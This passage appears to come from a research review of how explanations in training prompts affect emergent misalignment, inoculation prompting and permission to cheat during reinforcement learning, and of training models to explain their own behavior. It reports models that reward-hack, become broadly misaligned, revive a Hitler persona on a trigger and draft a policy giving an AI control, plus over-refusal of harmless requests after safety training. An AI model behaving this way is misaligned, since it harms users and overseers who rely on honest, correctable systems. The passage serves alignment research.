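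This comparison holds the outputs fixed more strictly than the honest-programs experiment does, because the educational and insecure datasets contain the same responses. The reason is also in the input rather than the output, so the model never learns to write it, and any effect must come from how the reason changes what the model learns from the code.

### Why an explanation in the prompt limits what a model learns

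Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that such an explanation works by making the response less surprising. Suppose a model gives a line of insecure code a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.5 after a request for insecure code. The line's loss is 4.6 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. When the loss is lower, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

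They call the deliberate use of this effect inoculation prompting. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Normally, the model carried both habits over to other conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never spoke Spanish without that prompt, but it still often wrote in capitals.

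They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code, on minor reward hacking, and on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets had made models broadly misaligned, and the prompt greatly reduced that misalignment. After training, the models still showed the narrow behavior without the prompt, including writing insecure code.

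This comparison includes some of the controls missing from the original. One was a placebo prompt, worded much like a prompt that described hidden errors in the code but without mentioning them. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless marker reduced misalignment, which suggests that the prompt's meaning mattered and extra words alone weren't enough.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues changed the meaning of a prompt without changing its words. They first taught a small Qwen model that it speaks Spanish when told "You are Bob", and the same sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The model had also learned to associate Alice with capital letters, but telling it that it was Alice worked less well against capitals. The effect seems to depend on what behavior the model associates with a prompt, though not reliably.

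These results complicate the idea that a reason protects the model by being innocent. Calling the assistant malicious doesn't excuse insecure code, but it still protected the model because it made such code more predictable. An educational purpose may help for the same reason, since it comes with an explicit request for vulnerabilities. To test whether innocence itself matters, a researcher could compare legitimate and harmful requests that make insecure code equally probable.

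The same explanation applies to the honest programs. GPT-4o-mini was likely to talk about tests when the prompt demanded passing them, and less likely to without that prompt. When the researchers deleted the prompt, the model had to change to make the same text probable. A later method by the same group, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize, reverses the swap. The model responds under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on those responses as if the prompt had permitted it, and learns to resist misbehavior even when it is allowed. Kutasov and colleagues' instruction to stop at nothing, placed before well-behaved responses, may have helped in a similar way.

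### Permission to cheat

The models in these experiments learned from text prepared in advance, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. Learning to cheat made them misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using such prompts when it trains Claude.

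Ordinary safety training was a less complete remedy than permission to cheat. It removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Permission changed what the model learned from cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models associate cheating with bad character because the two appear together in pretraining text, and that permission breaks this association.

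The timing of permission to cheat seems to matter. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to permit cheating and fine-tuned a model on the result, misalignment persisted, especially in the agent tests. A model may reason differently when it has permission to cheat, and rewriting the prompt afterward leaves the original reasoning in the text. The honest-programs experiment supports this explanation, because its text also kept signs of the prompt it was written under.

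How specific the permission is can also matter. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes a model that still cheated about 50 percent of the time in tests after training with a general instruction to cheat, and about 0 percent after training with an instruction that named the particular trick. These figures aren't comparable to the 75 to 90 percent, because they measure cheating itself and it refers to other misbehavior.

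*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a developer can give a model permission to cheat once, in training documents, instead of in every prompt. Models that learned to cheat under prompts presenting cheating as aligned behavior scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that never learned to cheat. The researchers then trained a model on synthetic documents with the same message. It stated the belief when asked, defended it in debates and against adversarial prompts, and judged its own cheating more favorably. But the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned as it learned to cheat.

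Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap when their altered model kept endorsing the Charter while choosing the cheaper crew. A prompt is in context each time the model learns a cheating response, but a belief learned from documents affects that learning only if the model draws on it, and apparently it often doesn't.

### What an explanation can hide

An explanation can also confine bad behavior to certain contexts without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the three code datasets. The educational models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the question came with a remark about preparing class materials and a note about legitimate purposes, they gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, even though the note ruled out intentional errors. When asked about gender roles this way, one replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models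 trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, as did GPT-4o after training on the educational dataset, at 0.3 percent.

Inoculated models had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a prompt describing them as a "malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, such as one asking for a truth-seeking AI. In another experiment, the training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and the examples matched Hitler's biography. A later instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could still trigger the Hitler persona. The model had evidently tied the behavior to the form of the prompt as much as to its meaning.

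A legitimate purpose may therefore help partly because it makes the training requests look different from the test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the more a question differed from the training data in the original model's internal activity, the less misaligned the answer was after training. Changing only the format of the data, for example by turning bad medical advice into short programs, lowered misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. Format can't explain why the placebo prompt failed, but its effect is a reason to test models on questions that resemble their training prompts.

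Dubiński and colleagues also tried putting the innocent reason in the response. Qwen3-32B gave wrong answers to trivia questions because its prompt described this as a game, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted a wrong answer. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on these responses, either with or without the reasoning, and kept the game prompt in both cases. At test time, they switched reasoning off and gave DeepSeek the same prompt with the standard questions.

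| Training responses | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, which they kept | 3.1% |

This experiment includes the control that the honest-programs experiment lacked. The innocent reasoning helped even though the model couldn't write any reasoning during the test, but about 12 of the 15 points of improvement remained when the reasoning was removed from the responses. Some of those 12 points may come from the empty reasoning tags left in the responses, and some from differences in the answers Qwen wrote after thinking. The text of the reasoning accounts for only the other 3 points.

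## Models trained to explain their own behavior

In the experiments so far, the reasons were mostly about a question, a task or a value, and researchers looked for better answers or actions. Researchers can also train a model to explain its own behavior, then compare the explanation with what the model does to see whether training changed the behavior, the model's description of it, or both.

### What models can say after learning from answers alone

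In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks, using training targets that contained only the answer. One task was an invented game on a 4-by-4 board, in which each player has one piece and can capture the other only from a "hot" square, which is a square of one color on a checkerboard. The training examples gave positions and best moves but never the rules. The other tasks were chess puzzles, sorting numbers, and a table lookup that required an unstated subtraction.

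Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the models generally couldn't give a correct reason for their answers. In the invented game, for example, a model's explanation was that the square *between* the two pieces had to be hot. Both models could often state the sorting rule, though most people would guess that rule too. In a version of the lookup that used addition, a model often named the right operation, but its guesses before training were right about as often.

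Even when the models could reason in words during reinforcement learning, they still couldn't state the rules. They learned the game while writing incoherent reasoning, much as some maze solvers wrote invalid searches before correct paths. They may have failed partly because they learned each task very narrowly. After long training on chess moves, they also became worse at writing about chess in general, so a bad explanation doesn't always mean that a model lacks access to its reasons.

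Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested a simpler rule by training Llama 3.1 8B on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced five ingredients, including garlic and butter. When asked what it would cook with, the model avoided all five for about 90 percent of new dishes, up from 4 percent before training. When asked which traditional ingredients it would avoid, it named 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48. Adding 20 examples that listed the banned ingredients didn't help. The low score may be due more to training having made the ingredients' names unlikely than to a lack of self-knowledge, since the model also mentioned them far less often when asked what a professional chef would use.

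### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

An explanation is simulatable if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that misstates the range of a programming function whose parameters are called "max" and "min". If the names misled the model, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Changing the names to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

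Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, use a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer correctly predicts 70 percent of a model's responses without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the gain is 0.5, because accuracy rose by half of the possible 30 points. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain.

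By this standard, an explanation is mere verbal justification if it sounds reasonable but doesn't help anyone predict the model's behavior. Another sign would be that the explanation stays the same when the behavior changes. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* calls for a causal link in both directions, so that changing what a model says about itself also changes what it does.

Simulatability doesn't require a good reason. Pres and colleagues point out that "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'" would be a useful explanation if true, although it would be a bad policy. Like the sentence about always boxing answers, it describes what the model does but not why.

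### Moving the explanation or the behavior

Self-CTRL, short for Self-Consistency Training with Reinforcement Learning, puts two questions to a model separately. One is an ordinary request, x, and the other, q, asks how the model handles requests of that kind. The model writes its response, y, without seeing its explanation, e, and writes the explanation without seeing the response. A scoring procedure then gives the pair a score, s, for how well they agree. The losses are:

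- behavior: −average of s × log p(y|x)
- explanation: −average of s × log p(e|q)
- combined: λ × behavior loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Suppose a model says that it refuses discriminatory requests but then helps with one. At λ = 0, training changes only the explanation, for instance by weakening the claim. At λ = 1, it changes only the behavior, so the model learns to refuse.

The first task used 100 imaginary coins with different chances of heads. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sequences of flips for all of them, and to state the chance of heads for 50. They then trained only the explanations for 40 of the other coins and left the last 10 out. With h heads and t tails in the model's own flips, a stated chance p earns the score:

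s = (h log p + t log(1 − p)) ÷ (h + t)

For 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 chance of heads scores −0.61 and stating 0.5 scores −0.69. The model is never shown the true chance during this stage.

Before the model was trained to explain its own behavior, it could write realistic flips for the coins it had learned from flips alone, but it couldn't describe them accurately. The researchers scored its descriptions with R², which is 1 if they match the model's own flips perfectly and 0 if they do no better than giving the average chance every time. On the ten held-out coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64 after the training. A model trained on the true chances for the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are a small test, but the improvement can't come from memorizing descriptions of these coins, because the model's training included none.

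In the second task, the model described how it handled each of ten categories of request, such as those involving privacy or stereotypes. Training used 756 requests from eight of these categories. Eight copies of the model, each instructed to favor or oppose a different moral theory, acted as jurors and judged whether a response followed the rule the model had stated. The varied instructions were meant to penalize vague rules, which jurors might interpret differently.

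The table gives the results for Llama. For the second column, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the explanation and wrote new requests that, according to the explanation, the model should refuse. The figures show how often the model refused. The third column comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Training | Simulatability gain | Refusals where the rule predicts them | Successful harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
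|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% | 1% |
| Explanation only (λ = 0) | 0.81 | 92% | somewhat below 15% | 3% |
| Both (λ = 0.5) | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior only (λ = 1) | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

At one end of the weight's range, the model described itself much better but behaved only a little more safely. At the other end, it became much safer, but its explanations did not help the observer. Pres and colleagues say that refusals of harmless requests did not increase substantially, but a rise from 1 to 10 percent would be noticeable in a product. MMLU scores stayed within about two points of the original.

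### Why the gain fell when behavior improved

The observer's accuracy without the explanation was 73.0 percent before training and 78.5 percent after behavior training. Its accuracy with the explanation must have been about 71 and 72 percent respectively, based on the formula for the gain. Behavior training therefore made the behavior easier to predict without the explanation, but left accuracy with the explanation about the same. After explanation training, accuracy was 73.2 percent without the explanation and about 95 percent with it.

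Pres and colleagues suggest that the untrained rules were too vague to push the model toward any particular behavior. Training the model to satisfy them made it generally cautious, which an observer would expect anyway. That could reduce the gain to zero, but a negative gain means the explanation misled the observer. Pres and colleagues also consider that the model may have learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

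A model's description of its behavior can improve while the behavior stays bad. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize, and the original model writes it. After explanation training, the model's stated rule for requests about AI identity and human control is that it won't provide credit-card hacking instructions or descriptions of suicide methods. It still writes the policy, and all eight jurors find the response consistent with the rule, despite instructions to reject irrelevant rules. The rule does help an observer predict that the model will comply, but it does so by forbidding things that hardly anyone would ask for in that category.

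The model trained on behavior refuses the same request because the policy would concentrate power unfairly. But its stated rule only forbids claims of consciousness or emotion, so the refusal doesn't follow from the rule. This makes it doubtful that the stated rules caused the safety gain. As a baseline, Pres and colleagues trained another model on a judge's assessment of each response, with no stated rule. It did slightly better than the behavior-trained model at refusing the requests that Gemini expected it to refuse. Scoring responses against rules from other categories would help show how much the content of the rules matters.

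The training also needs examples on both sides of a rule. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so there were too few refusals to check its descriptions of them against, and simulatability improved very little. In earlier attempts, models often ended up giving "be safe" as the rule for every kind of request, which is easy to agree with but does little to predict what the model will do.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

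Self-CTRL scores explanations against what the model currently does. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when the training explanations stay fixed while the model keeps changing. They inserted a hint such as "Hint: A" into MMLU questions and asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without the hint. They found the correct explanations by running the original model on each question with and without the hint.

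Training used the ordinary loss on these explanations, plus a penalty for moving the model's answers away from the original ones:

loss = −log p(explanation) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The answers still changed somewhat. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the trained model answers B both times, an accurate explanation would be that removing the hint does not change the answer. A model that had only memorized its training data would still give the training explanation.

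On held-out questions, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior 88 percent of the time and the original model's behavior 78.5 percent of the time. When the two behaviors required different explanations, the trained model's explanation fit its current behavior in 79 percent of cases. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call introspective coupling, in judgments of Reddit users' conduct (82 percent) and in refusals that depended on the user's stated role (63 percent). Without explanation training, a model given a few worked examples in its prompt gave correct explanations only 14 to 18 percent of the time.

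Several controls make simpler accounts less likely:

- The new behavior might have been easier to explain. But when a fresh copy of the original Qwen learned the changed model's answers and explanations, it explained that model correctly only 78.5 percent of the time.
- The model might have needed explanations of its own behavior. But training on Llama's explanations, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53 percent of cases, still produced coupling. Accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent.
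- Without the penalty, the model's answers changed much more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one.

In another experiment, the researchers kept updating the training explanations so that a set share matched the current model and the rest were randomly wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent matched, and accuracy collapsed at 60 percent or below. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which Llama's explanations worked even though they probably matched the trained model only a little over half the time. Llama differs from Qwen in systematic ways, which may disrupt training less than random errors do, and the two experiments also used different learning rates. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, partly because higher learning rates strengthened the coupling even as the model's behavior moved further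 from the training explanations.

### Behavior learned without explanations

Guo and colleagues also asked the model to explain behavior that the training data didn't explain. Alongside the ordinary explanation training, they trained the model on nonsense science questions, such as which label a "sorvian crystal specimen" receives, and gave only the answers. They then added hints to the questions and asked the model to explain what effect the hints had.

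The model explained its behavior correctly 90.5 percent of the time on the nonsense questions it had trained on, and 79.8 percent of the time on new ones. A second model, with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions, explained the first model's behavior no better than chance. A correct explanation had to say whether the hint changed the model's answer and name the answer it would give without the hint. On the new questions, the model simply followed the hint, so a change was easy to guess, but its answers without the hint were spread almost evenly over the four choices.

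Guo and colleagues also tested less artificial changes by adding training on ordinary conversations, on warm replies that make models more likely to agree with users, or on direct refusals. In each case, the model's explanations matched its new behavior better than its original behavior.

These results are much better than those of the models that couldn't state the rules of a game, but the task is also easier. The question about the hint includes the entire original question, so the model can find the right explanation by answering again as if the hint were absent. It doesn't have to know why it picked that answer or why the hint influenced it. This would explain how it could describe behavior it had never seen explained.

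Evidence from inside the network fits this account. Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another, one layer and token at a time. The copies that most changed the model's hinted answer also tended to change its explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. For the answer without the hint, they found a clear relation in only one of the two directions of copying.

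### Self-knowledge or a good prediction

Hinted questions have one planted cause and a short list of possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change it. This also improved predictions about hints, which the training hadn't included. Training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. Llama learned to predict Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen learned to predict its own, so the researchers found no sign that a model had special access to the causes of its own behavior.

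*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. A version of Qwen3.6-27B learned to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate observer role, and was then tested on detecting behavior such as flattery and cheating. It scored 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, but an outside model without this training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts. The larger models may therefore have done badly for reasons other than a lack of introspective access, so 0.828 is the fairer comparison.

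In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that behavior alone can't establish strong claims of introspection, because a model may be using surface cues. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their model has full access to its own computation. Their results do rule out, at least for hints, the possibility that the model gives the same explanation whatever it does. Self-CTRL's explanation training rules out, at least for Llama's refusals, the possibility that the model's stated rules sound good but predict nothing.

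Neither study shows that changing a model's explanations changes its behavior in the same direction. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on Llama's explanations, Qwen's answers did not become more like Llama's, though the penalty kept them close to Qwen's original answers. Without the penalty, training on explanations did change the model's behavior, mainly its answers to questions that contained hints, but the behavior moved away from what the explanations described.
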